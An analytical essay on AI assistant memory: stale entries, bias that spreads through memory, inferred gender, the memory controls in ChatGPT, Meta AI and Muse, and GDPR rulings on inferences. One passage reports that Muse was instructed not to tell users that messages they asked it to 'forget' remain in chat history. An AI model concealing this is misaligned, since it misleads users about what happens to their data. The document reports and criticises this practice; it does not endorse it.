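*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose preferences eventually reversed. During the reversal, a memory that only added entries led to the right choice 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent with no memory. Presumably, recent feedback was usually enough to choose correctly, and the old profile led to wrong choices.

TEPA, the researchers' own system, gives each entry a key for its subject, such as "diet", and a value, such as "vegetarian". New evidence with the same key either supports the value or conflicts with it. From the number of supporting observations, s, and conflicting ones, f, the system estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

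q = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2).

An entry with one observation for it and four against has a q of 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29. TEPA moves an entry to an archive when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or earlier if recent evidence mostly contradicts it. A fuller version of TEPA also tests a new entry on a few tasks before using it. It made the right choice 87.2 percent of the time during the reversal.

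That is only slightly better than having no memory, and over the whole simulation the two were statistically indistinguishable. TEPA prevented the harm that old entries caused but added little benefit. Because simple programs made the choices, the simulation doesn't show how strongly an outdated entry would mislead a language model.

In another test, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions about single facts that had changed. It was right 58 percent of the time when the memory kept everything and 89 percent of the time with TEPA. But a memory that kept only the newest value also reached 89 percent. When users state a change outright, keeping the newest value may be all a system needs. TEPA's default rule would be too slow in such cases, because a user would have to say "I've started eating fish" three times before the system revised its belief.

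The method also depends on correct keys. A system that files "eats fish" under hobbies won't detect the conflict with "vegetarian". When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the keys in a test of choosing software tools, TEPA's success rate during a reversal fell from 95 to 78 percent.

Even when the system finds the new fact, the model may not use it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones. Given the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated fact.

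Many of the outdated facts were true in the real world. For example, an early statement said that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one said that Thomas Kyd did. The models may therefore have relied on their training instead of the later statement. Training doesn't tell them a particular user's diet, so the effect could be weaker for that kind of fact. But they do associate knitting with women, so for a user who knits, an old entry that says "woman" might still influence them after the user has said "I'm a man".

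Poikarayil and colleagues suggest that memory systems retire outdated facts, give them less weight or mark them as inactive. Their results favor retiring outdated facts, because the models made these errors even though the prompt explained which statements were newer.

### How one bad entry leads to others

An entry can also influence answers on subjects that have no logical connection to it. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges in which a user asked exam questions. In up to 30 percent of these, another model had added a prejudiced aside, for instance by blaming a setback on the supposed failings of some group. After every 20 exchanges, the assistant scored imaginary people for salary, creditworthiness and similar purposes. The descriptions differed only in a trait such as race, age or religion, so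 an unbiased assistant would give every group the same average. The researchers measured

bias = √(average over groups of (the group's mean score − the overall mean)²).

This measure grew by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges for DeepSeek V3.1 with the memory system Mem0, but hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Individual scores range from 0 to 100. When the asides expressed only one kind of prejudice, about 70 percent of the measured effects on other kinds were increases. Random variation alone would produce increases about half the time, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that one kind of prejudice spreads to others.

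The researchers added the prejudice themselves, and few real users would supply so much of it. The experiment therefore shows that remembering a user's grievances can bias an assistant's judgments about other people, but not how quickly this happens in normal use.

The paper's remedy is to have a separate model without any memory inspect each entry and, if it suspects bias, attach a note naming the type of bias and the group it favors. The assistant can then read the entry as the user's opinion. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the inspector, the growth in bias fell from 5.65 to 2.55 points. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it rose to 6.25, so a weak inspector may not help. The paper's introduction describes tagging entries before storage, but its method section describes tagging them after retrieval. A tag added before storage would stay with the entry permanently, even if the inspector was wrong.

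Memory also changes what users say, which then becomes part of the memory. For *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) built 300 simulated users from US census records, each with 24 attributes such as income, marital status and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each user in 80 conversations with one of four other models. The system recorded the conversations in every run, but the assistant could read the record only in some runs.

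In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the system records it. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes the user works shifts, and the user confirms this and adds a detail, which the system also records. After the assistant's first reply, 18.5 percent of users' messages revealed the exact value of an attribute when the assistant could read its memory, compared with 12.1 percent when it couldn't. The rates did not differ significantly before that reply, so the extra disclosure came from how the assistant used its memory.

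The effect builds on itself. For ten conversations, the researchers removed all of the assistant's mentions of certain attributes. Users' first disclosures of those attributes' exact values fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000 attributes, 2.3 times the drop the researchers had predicted from the effect on the user's next message alone.

Most values the assistant repeated were correct, but wrong ones could become entrenched. If the assistant writes "as a busy mum" to a man who only wants a recipe, he may not bother to object. In the simulations, summaries sometimes recorded such unchallenged guesses, although the summarizer had instructions to record only what the user said. Memory systems shouldn't treat a user's silence as confirmation.

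Users who correct a wrong value reveal the true one. Refusing to discuss the attribute didn't protect them either. In runs where users had instructions not to state their attributes, those without health insurance refused to discuss insurance more often than others did. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned toward "uninsured", including for users who had insurance.

These users were simulated, and real people may object more or less readily. For all eight people in a pilot, the system inferred more attributes for the first time while memory was on than while it was off. The most effective remedy was to instruct the assistant not to state or presuppose users' attributes, or ask users to confirm them, unless the users raise them. In the two models the researchers tried it on, this reduced what could be inferred to about the level without memory and left helpfulness unchanged. Anonymizing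 the users' messages or the stored summaries reduced quality more.

### Decay, expiry and asking again

Some entries become outdated without any new message. "User is running a marathon in April" contains its own expiry date. A broken leg has an approximate one, after which the user may well cycle to work again. For other entries, the system has to consider how often such facts change. If a share h of them changes in each period, the probability that an entry that was once true still holds after t periods is

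P(still true) = (1 − h)ᵗ.

A single rate of decay for all entries doesn't work, because it would either discard a nut allergy too soon or keep a finished project for too long. Suppose, to use invented rates, that 10 percent of vegetarians gave up their diet each year and 10 percent of work projects ended each week. After three years, 73 percent of the vegetarians would still be vegetarian, but after half a year, only 6 percent of the projects would still be running.

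The age of an entry matters less for a guess about gender, because people's gender rarely changes. If the system guesses a user's gender from the fact that they knit, the guess is about as weak after a year as on the first day. The system should mark it as a guess from the start because it lacks evidence.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, keep guesses and facts apart in this way. A new guess starts with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.70. Unless it records an explicit event, it fades while nothing supports it. Each supporting message raises its confidence w by a fraction η of the remaining distance to 1,

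new w = w + η × (1 − w),

and the guess becomes a fact when w reaches 0.80. The fading is sensible, but the promotion can go wrong. Suppose "User is a woman" starts at 0.55 and the system sets η to 0.3 for each further question about knitting. After three questions, the confidence has risen to 0.69, 0.78 and 0.85, and the guess has become a fact. Under Bayes' rule, the extra questions would add almost nothing.

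When a message contradicts a stored fact, PreCoMem records the new fact and lowers the confidence of the old one. This works well in the paper's example of a user who gradually switches from coffee to tea. But it is a poor way to handle a user's correction of their recorded gender, because the old entry stays in the store with some confidence.

An assistant can also check an old entry with the user, for instance before ordering food for a wedding. The findings of Kaneko and colleagues suggest asking "Does anyone have dietary requirements?" instead of "Are you still vegetarian?" The open question doesn't repeat the stored belief, and it works even if the entry was never true.

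### What to archive and what to erase

Outdated entries can still be useful if the system keeps them in an archive, away from normal retrieval. If the user gives up fish again, the system can restore the old entry with the recipes they liked. The assistant can also use the archive to explain why it recommended a certain restaurant last spring. A note of a withdrawn inference can keep the system from drawing it again. For the father who knits, the stated fact "User is a dad" already prevents this, so the system doesn't need to keep a note that it once took him for a woman.

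A name change can need different handling from a change of diet. If a transgender woman tells the assistant her new name and the system handles both changes the same way, it will write something like "User was called Daniel until September." ChatGPT's memory already rewrites plans in this style once their date has passed. The sentence would be accurate, but it would give the model both her former and current names. In experiments by Poikarayil and colleagues, models given both an outdated fact and a current one sometimes used the outdated one, so the assistant could put her former name in a cover letter.

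It may also be wrong to record her gender as something that changed. Many transgender people say that they have always been the gender they now state, which makes the old entry a mistake, while others describe a change. The system can avoid deciding between these accounts by storing what she says now and erasing the old name and gender by default, without adding "formerly". If she needs the former name, perhaps to request an old diploma, she can ask the assistant to keep it for that purpose. The same default makes sense for other details that could harm someone even when recorded as past, such as a religion they have left.

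When a system erases a former name, it also has to erase any copies. When Stashbird deletes a conversation, it leaves its running summary of all the conversations unchanged, so a deleted name could survive there. The system also has to withdraw inferences that rested on the name, such as "User is a man". An old email or an imported profile could later bring the name back. A list of forbidden names could block it, but the list would preserve the former name. It is safer to store only the name the user uses now, with a rule that no other source may replace it.

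## What can users see and correct, and what do they want to?

A transgender woman who wants her former name gone from ChatGPT may have to delete it in five places listed by OpenAI: the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in her library, and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

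### What the products let users change

ChatGPT users can type a correction into the memory summary, or highlight a passage and correct it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. This option suits someone who doesn't want to hear about a former partner, but it is a poor way to fix a false belief. An assistant that wrongly believes a user is ill could stop mentioning the illness and still suggest a gentler running plan.

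Another option deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off. The old chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again. To permanently remove a belief, the user has to find every conversation it could have come from. This is especially hard for inferences. If ChatGPT inferred that a user is a woman from her request for a knitting pattern, searching her chats for "woman" won't find that request.

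ChatGPT sometimes lists sources below an answer, such as a past chat or an email. The user can open a source or mark it as not relevant, and can delete it if it is a chat. Checking these sources is the easiest way to trace a belief, but it works only after the belief has affected an answer.

Meta AI has simpler controls. According to an older Meta help page, users can tell the assistant to forget something, as in "Forget that I'm a vegan", or delete details from a list in the settings. The assistant may still mention a deleted detail if the user has recently talked about it. Deleting details also doesn't change the profile data and inferred interests that Meta AI uses.

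Meta's Muse is an assistant that can send emails and make purchases for its users. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that users can always tell it to "forget" specific things. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported that users can also open the files Muse writes and read its internal instructions. Those instructions direct Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud", so the files may contain guesses that other products would hide. TIME doubted that most users know the files exist.

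Muse is less open about deletion. When a user asks it to forget something, the message where they shared it may remain in the chat. TIME found an instruction not to tell users this. A user who asked Muse to forget a former name could therefore believe it was gone while it was still in the chat.

| | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can view | A summary or a list of entries | A list of remembered details | The files Muse writes |
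| Whether inferences are visible | Possibly, but OpenAI describes no label for them | Meta's help page doesn't mention a label for them | Yes, in the files |
| Where users can look for sources | Under some answers | Not covered by the help page | In the session logs |
| How users can fix an error | Correct or delete it | Delete the detail | Tell Muse to forget it |
| What deleting a memory can leave behind | Chats, files and emails | A detail from recent chats | The original message |
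| What users can export | Chat history | Account information | A copy of Muse's files |

If a Claude user on a paid plan deletes a memory topic, the assistant could still find the same information by searching old chats. Gemini's Personal Intelligence can draw a conclusion about the user while it answers a question, so there may be no entry to correct.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep inferences hidden. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on an early version of memory for Microsoft's Bing. The team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but people objected to lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team "had to hide it." Hiding the profile ended the complaints but also kept users from correcting the claims.

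### How 18 people judged inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues found much less hostility when they ran the Reflective Layer on the exported chat histories of 18 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant explored the results for about 15 minutes, then chose the inference that stood out most in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behavior, relationships and goals. The tool then added the remaining inference it rated most sensitive in each category. This gave 215 inferences, 12 for every participant except one, who had only a single inference about relationships.

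Participants rated 77 percent of the inferences as accurate (4 or 5 on a five-point scale). Their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5. Afterward they reported feeling far more interested (4.3 out of 5) than upset (1.7). One said the tool was almost like a journal because it revealed patterns they hadn't noticed when reading their own chats.

Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman saw an inference that she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. It brought back that period, and she was startled by how much she had shared with OpenAI. Participants rated an average of 12 inferences each, and the published counts include at least 37 that made them uncomfortable, or about two per person. People who could see a full profile would probably find more such inferences.

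Surprise mattered about as much as intrusiveness. Participants' comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for those they found intrusive but had expected, and 4.82 for those they found neither intrusive nor surprising. When the tool inferred that one participant might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected her earlier chats to lead to it.

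Participants had picked half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool had picked the other half because they were sensitive, so the 77 percent doesn't measure the tool's overall accuracy. The tool's inferences may also differ from ChatGPT's own.

The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Fifteen used language models every day, and all were willing to let a research tool analyze their chats. People who use an assistant twice a month, or who would never upload their history, might react differently. The researchers measured feelings only afterward, so they can't tell whether seeing the inferences made anyone more or less worried. Participants also knew that the inferences would stay in the study's software unless they chose to share them, and they might be more upset to find the same inferences in a company's permanent records.

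### Wrong, unwanted or passed on

Wrong inferences were much more likely than accurate ones to make participants uncomfortable. The published figures imply that participants rated about 34 inferences as inaccurate, and that 22 of these made them uncomfortable. Only 15 of the 166 accurate ones did. One participant had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Participants wanted to correct or remove such inferences.

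Correction doesn't help when the inference is true. One participant saw a conclusion about legal records that related to their gender identity and called it "a little bit of a violation", especially in the current political climate. Another didn't want the tool to reveal the direction of their unpublished research. These participants needed a way to limit who could see the inference or what a system could do with it.

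Other accurate inferences seemed unnecessary rather than sensitive. Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate ones as not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. In all, 17 of the 18 participants described at least one accurate inference that went further than they thought it should.

Monteiro and colleagues argue that giving users better control could improve both privacy and usefulness, because the inferences that bothered people were often also wrong or useless. This is convincing for wrong inferences, but a true inference about an illness can be both unwelcome and useful, and a user who blocks it may get worse advice. Usefulness and comfort did tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.61, and some participants said they would accept feeling a little uneasy if the assistant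 saved them time.

Participants were least comfortable when inferences about them left the platform. Their average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy averaged 3.56 for use by the AI company. One explained that they had knowingly traded some privacy for help with emails. Participants had made no such trade with advertisers, and some feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other weaknesses.

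The questions always paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people distrust advertisers or dislike targeted advertising whoever does it. About half of the participants found outside tools that act for them too abstract to judge separately. One participant was less bothered by advertisements than by an assistant that changes how it talks to the user, saying, "I think that's when it gets creepy." Companies may therefore be wrong to assume that users who trust a platform welcome implicit personalization.

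Participants were also more comfortable with the platform using inferences about their interests (4.17) than about their relationships (3.11). A company could restrict relationship inferences by default and let users allow them. But Monteiro and colleagues warn against banning whole categories, because people disagreed widely about inferences within the same category.

A single off switch doesn't address these objections well, because a wrong inference needs correction, while a true but private one may only need limits on its use. Participants wanted the system to ask each time before passing an inference to others. Meta's products follow different rules on this. Meta says Muse doesn't share conversations with the company's advertising systems, but according to its older help page for Meta AI, conversations can be used to personalize ads in some regions.

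### When a deleted belief comes back

Suppose a man finds "User is a woman" in his assistant's memory and deletes it. The next day he asks about a sweater, and the question alone leads the model to represent him as a woman again. If he asks in Spanish, the assistant may still use the feminine form *estás lista*.

Deletion may only delay the mistake. If r is the chance that a new chat contains a cue strong enough to produce the guess again, then the chance that it returns within n chats is

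P(guess returns) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,

assuming that the chats are independent. If one chat in ten contains such a cue, the chance is 65 percent within ten chats and 88 percent within twenty.

Users may also be able to correct a model's internal representation of them. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that appeared beside the chat window. It used linear probes to show how an open model represented the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as the conversation went on. If users changed a reading, the software steered the model's activations to match. People who tried it valued seeing the readings, used them to uncover biased behavior, and felt more in control.

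A feeling of control is weaker evidence than a measured change in the answers, but later work by the group supports the idea behind the dashboard. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions for the same four traits in the activations of several open chatbots. Showing that the chatbots use these directions was difficult, because if women and men ask different questions, they will get different answers even from a model that doesn't use gender.

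The researchers therefore used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular step. Such a test usually changes a cue in the input, measures how the answer changes, and checks how much of that change depends on the internal representation. Chen and colleagues concluded that the internal user model probably helps determine the answers. Steering it changed the style and content of the answers.

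A dashboard could help the man with the sweater by letting him change "woman" to "man". It may be less useful to someone who wants the assistant to assume nothing, because steering toward "no information" failed in the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues. A dashboard can show only the traits for which someone has trained a probe, and if a probe is inaccurate, users may try to correct a belief the model doesn't have.

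The written-memory controls that OpenAI and Meta describe don't give users this kind of access. The simplest alternative is to replace the deleted entry with "User is a man", which gives the model contrary evidence whenever it reads its memory. This is better than only deleting the entry, although stereotyped cues can sometimes override a stated identity. It works only for people willing to have their gender on record.

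### What the remedies ask of users

A user who prefers to keep their gender private could store an instruction such as "Don't infer my gender." This takes a few seconds, and a similar instruction worked well in the tests by Panda and colleagues. But the models in those tests were asked directly who had written a text. An instruction may stop a model from naming a trait while the trait still affects its recommendations.

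The user also has to know what to forbid. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from their writing. In their own study, the inferences that troubled people most were often ones they hadn't expected, and users can't write rules in advance against those. A specific rule, such as "Don't infer that I'm pregnant," can also reveal the user's secret to every later model and anyone else who opens the memory. "Don't make assumptions about my health" reveals less, but an assistant that applied it too broadly might leave out a warning about a medicine.

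Companies could spare users this work by making restraint the default for sensitive traits and letting people opt in to more. Someone who wants advice suited to their religion could then say so, and everyone else wouldn't have to change any settings.

Showing the source of each belief requires less effort from users at the start, because they can ignore the sources until something looks wrong. In the Reflective Layer, participants could open the messages behind an inference. They used these messages to work out whether the tool had misunderstood the context or invented something, and then decide whether to correct the claim or restrict its use. A person who sees "User is interested in acting" next to a message about a business course can spot the error at once.

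Checking a sentence in a summary against its sources becomes laborious when the sentence draws on thirty chats. A system could show the two or three messages that contributed most and let the user open the rest. Even then, few people will check every entry, so showing sources helps users investigate an error they have noticed more than it helps them find errors.

Asking users to confirm each memory before it is saved would catch some mistakes earlier, but the time this takes depends on how freely the system infers. The average donor in the study by Dash and colleagues had 32 memory entries. At five seconds each, approving them all would take less than three minutes, spread over months or years. In MirageBench's pilot, GPT-5.5 held 125 inferences after eight messages, which would take more than ten minutes to approve.

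An assistant could save stated facts without asking and request confirmation only for inferences. GPT-4o rated about 23 percent of the ChatGPT entries as going beyond what the user had stated, so the average donor would have answered about seven questions. But the assistant would have to recognize its own inferences, and it would not ask about any it mistook for stated facts.

Asking users to approve every small action can also lead them to approve requests reflexively, Meta executives said, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They were talking about actions such as sending an email, but the problem could be worse for memory. If a user taps "yes" without reading, the system may record its own guess as something the user confirmed, and later models will have less reason to doubt it. The record should therefore distinguish a tap on a button from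 a statement in the user's own words.

The question can also cause harm, for example if "Should I remember that you're pregnant?" appears while a colleague is looking at the screen. A notice that there is a new entry in the memory settings would be more discreet, and the user could delete the entry there without giving a reason.

The assistant doesn't need to ask about some inferences because it doesn't need to keep them. One participant wanted information that was useful for a single task to disappear afterward, as it would in a temporary chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but users have to think of the option before they begin. If an assistant discarded task details by default, users wouldn't have to predict which conversations will become personal.

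### People who can't correct anything

Muse also keeps notes on people who have never used it. According to TIME, it updates pages every hour about people whom users mention in chats or who appear in the messages and emails it reads. The pages cover how the user met each person, their shared interests and past arguments, and "tensions and alliances" in the group. TIME based this on Muse's internal instructions, which describe what it should record but don't show how accurate the pages are. Meta didn't dispute the findings. Muse had about 4 million users at the time, and many more people must appear in their messages.

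Some of this helps the people concerned. In Meta's example, Muse recalls guests' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. A guest with a nut allergy would probably be glad of that, but may feel differently about a page that describes a quarrel from the host's side, especially if Muse later uses that page to write the guest a message.

When asked about the pages, Meta's spokesperson referred to information about others "that you choose to share." But the guest didn't choose this; they emailed a friend, and the friend's assistant read the email. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were comfortable with ChatGPT partly because they had decided to use it, and were much less comfortable with outsiders, which is what Meta is to the guest.

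All the controls described above belong to the account holder. The guest can't open the page, see which email it came from or tell Muse to forget it. If ten friends use Muse, there may be ten pages about the guest, each on a separate virtual machine and each based on a different friend's account of events. A correction to one of them wouldn't reach the others. (A later section covers the legal rights to access and correction.)

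TIME reports that Muse's agents also send some of their observations to Meta to improve the product, after removing names and other identifying details. These "shared lessons" include when Muse's reminders are most persuasive. Once an observation has no name attached, even the user it came from would have trouble finding and withdrawing it.

The company could avoid much of this by letting Muse store what a user needs to remember about a friend, such as the allergy, but not draw conclusions about the friend's character or loyalties. For now, the guest's best option is to ask the host to tell Muse to forget them. They would first have to know that the host uses Muse, and the original messages might remain.

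## What does data protection law require of inferences about a person?

Suppose a man who knits finds the line "User is probably a woman" in his assistant's memory. If he lives in the European Union, the GDPR gives him rights over his personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether or not he complains, the company running the assistant needs a legal ground for keeping the line, such as his consent or its own legitimate interest. Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate and "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose.

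Four of the Court's judgments explain much of what these duties mean for inferences. None concerns an AI assistant, so applying them to memory entries requires interpretation.

### Is a guess about someone personal data?

In 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam for the fourth time. He asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner refused to investigate, saying that exam scripts were not generally personal data.

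In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. The Court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, which defined personal data in basically the same way, as "any information" relating to a person. It held that this includes opinions and assessments if they are linked to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments were linked to Nowak in all three ways, because they assessed his performance, were meant to record that assessment, and could affect his career.

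The line about the knitter seems to meet the same conditions. It describes him, the company keeps it to tailor answers to him, and it can lead the assistant to address him as a woman. The word "probably" doesn't change this, since an examiner's opinion can be uncertain too. On this reading, every entry in a user's memory is personal data. When Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label memory entries, it classified only 28 percent as personal data.

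Data protection law is harder to apply to the internal user model. Activations that represent the man as a woman also affect the answers he gets, so they could count as personal data. But a system usually discards them soon after it answers, so there may be nothing left to give him when he asks for a copy.

Companies may also be able to withhold some of their reasoning. In 2014, the Court ruled that the legal analysis in a person's immigration file was not personal data. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, called this restriction wrong and contrary to the purpose of data protection. *Nowak* took a broader view of personal data without overruling the 2014 decision, but it excluded the exam questions from the candidate's data. A company might therefore argue that the knitter has a right to see the inference "probably a woman" but not the general association between knitting and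 women that produced it.

### What people can ask to see

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court has held that "copy" refers to the personal data rather than the document that contains them, and that the data must be complete. A memory summary that leaves out details, as ChatGPT's does by design, would probably not satisfy a request under Article 15.

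People can also ask for the source of data the company didn't collect from them, but the company has to provide only the information it has. If its system inferred that a user was "probably a woman" from a question about knitting but never recorded that link, the user may learn nothing about the source.

These rights belong to the person the data describes, who may not be the account holder. Where the GDPR applies, a dinner guest who has never used Muse could ask Meta for the page that a friend's assistant keeps about them. Meta would have to confirm that the "Jo" on the page is the person asking.

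The page may also contain the host's personal data. The CJEU recognized in *Nowak* that the same information can relate to several people, since an examiner's comments relate to both the candidate and the examiner. Under the GDPR, providing a copy must not harm the rights of others. If the page describes a quarrel from the host's side, Meta might have to remove some of the host's private remarks before giving the guest a copy.

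### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online. The declarations named spouses and partners. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counts as processing special-category data if it can indirectly reveal the person's sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits such processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The prohibition covers data "revealing" religion or political opinions and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court held that both terms include indirect disclosure, because limiting "concerning"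 to direct statements would weaken the protection of the most sensitive data.

By analogy, a memory system that is designed not to store "User has diabetes" may still process health data if it stores "User needs a refrigerator for medical supplies" and "User orders low-sugar meals". In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to learn it. A wrong guess that a user is gay could therefore also be special-category data.

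Taken literally, this rule would require explicit consent or another exception for nearly every memory feature, because someone could deduce health problems or political views from almost any long chat history. The Lithuanian case involved a public website and a deduction that any visitor could make from one name. A court might require a closer link between the data and the deduction before it applied the same rule to a private list of recipes.

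Gender is not one of the special categories, so "User is probably a woman" is ordinary personal data. Being transgender isn't one either. A note about hormone treatment concerns health, which is a special category, but a former name stored beside a current one may reveal that someone is transgender without clearly falling into any of the categories.

### Does the assistant need to know?

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an LGBT+ association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. The case went to France's Council of State, which asked the CJEU whether the company could require a title in order to personalize its messages.

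The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) explains that a company can't justify collecting passengers' titles (such as "Mr" or "Ms") as necessary for the contract, because it can transport a passenger without knowing how to address them. It could use generic, inclusive wording instead, which the Court called "a workable and less intrusive solution."

The company might still have relied on a legitimate interest. Under the ruling, reproduced by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights in *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, it can't do so if it didn't tell customers what the interest was, if it used more data than strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweighed the interest, for example because of a risk of discrimination. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU finds customer's title is not necessary data for the purchase*, the Court gave no weight to social convention when it assessed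 necessity, and thought that people buying a train ticket shouldn't have to expect the company to process their gender identity. The Council of State later ruled against the compulsory title, as Particle News' *France's Council of State prohibits mandatory use of Mr or Ms* reports. Gender data may still be justified for some services, such as women-only sleeper compartments.

This resembles the choice between the gendered *estás lista* and the neutral *ya puedes empezar*. If the neutral sentence works as well, it is hard to see why the assistant needs to guess the user's gender. The guess may be more intrusive than SNCF's form, because the customers knew what they had told the company.

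An assistant's provider can argue, as a railway cannot, that tailoring is closer to the service itself, because people who turn memory on have asked for personalized answers. But that argument is stronger for remembering that a user knits than for guessing his gender.

The Court also held that a possible right to object is irrelevant to whether processing is necessary. A company would therefore struggle to defend an unnecessary inference by pointing out that users can switch memory off.

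The judgment doesn't prohibit companies from asking customers how they want to be addressed. Recent-ECL, a blog on European consumer law, infers from the reasoning that an optional field for this could be lawful with the customer's consent. An assistant could offer the same field and leave it empty if the user doesn't answer.

### Correcting a recorded gender

Hungary recognized VP, an Iranian, as a refugee in 2014 because of his transgender identity. His medical certificates described him as born female with a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered him as female. When he asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because he hadn't proved that he had undergone surgery.

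The CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), on the Deldits case, explains that whether data are accurate depends on why the authority collected them. If the purpose was to identify VP, a transgender man, the gender entry would appear to refer to his lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth. The authority has to correct an inaccurate entry even though Hungarian law offers no procedure for recognizing a person's gender. It may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery.

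The ruling concerns public registers, but the right to rectification also applies to private companies. An assistant records a user's gender mainly to address them correctly, so the record should match their lived gender. Because an assistant's memory, unlike a public register, doesn't have to be reliable for official purposes, the user's own statement should be enough. A company that demanded an identity document before changing "man" to "woman" would struggle to justify it. The same reasoning supports a non-binary user's correction, and a memory entry isn't limited to a fixed list of options.

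FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) lists "data incorrect from the time of inclusion" among the subjects of the case. VP asked for a correction rather than an update, in the terms used earlier, because the entry had never been true.

Whether a record is accurate can also depend on how its field is labelled. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a later case before Hungary's supreme court, in which a woman relied on *Deldits* in seeking to change "male" to "female" in the population register. She argued that the field was labelled "sex", not "sex at birth", so it should reflect her lived gender. An assistant can avoid that dispute by storing only what it needs, such as "Address the user as *she*".

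### How can "probably" be inaccurate?

In the earlier example, 60 of the 80 people who asked about knitting were women and 20 were men. If an assistant records "User is probably a woman" for all 80, it isn't obvious whether the record is inaccurate for the 20 men, because it describes the evidence correctly but suggests the wrong gender.

European regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling give the example of a medical practice whose computer places a patient in a group that is likely to get heart disease. The guidelines say that this classification isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never gets the disease, because it may be statistically correct. The patient can still ask the practice to add a supplementary statement to the record.

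Unlike future heart disease, gender is something the user already knows. Once the knitter writes "I'm a man", the stored guess about his gender is wrong even as an estimate, because it doesn't reflect the best available evidence. The company should remove the guess, since adding a statement beside it would leave a model with two conflicting entries, and models sometimes use the outdated one.

If a user has told the assistant nothing about himself, whether an entry about him is accurate depends partly on its purpose. In *Nowak*, the candidate had no right to correct his wrong answers, because the exam was meant to show what he knew at the time. The CJEU said exam data would be inaccurate if, for example, scripts were assigned to the wrong candidate or comments misreported the examiner's assessment. An assistant makes the first kind of mistake when it attributes a pasted job description to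 the user. It makes the second when it estimates a 75 percent chance that the user is a woman and stores "User is a woman".

But comparing the model to an examiner makes it hard to challenge bad reasoning. Suppose a model counts one remark about knitting three times and concludes with 96 percent confidence that a male user is a woman. The company could argue that the entry is accurate because it correctly records the model's assessment. The user's better argument is that the entry is meant to help the assistant address him and fails to do so.

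In its guidance on AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office advises companies to mark inferences in their records as statistically informed guesses, and to note where the data came from and which system drew the inference. This keeps a guess from being mistaken for a stated fact, but the guess may still be unnecessary or harmful.

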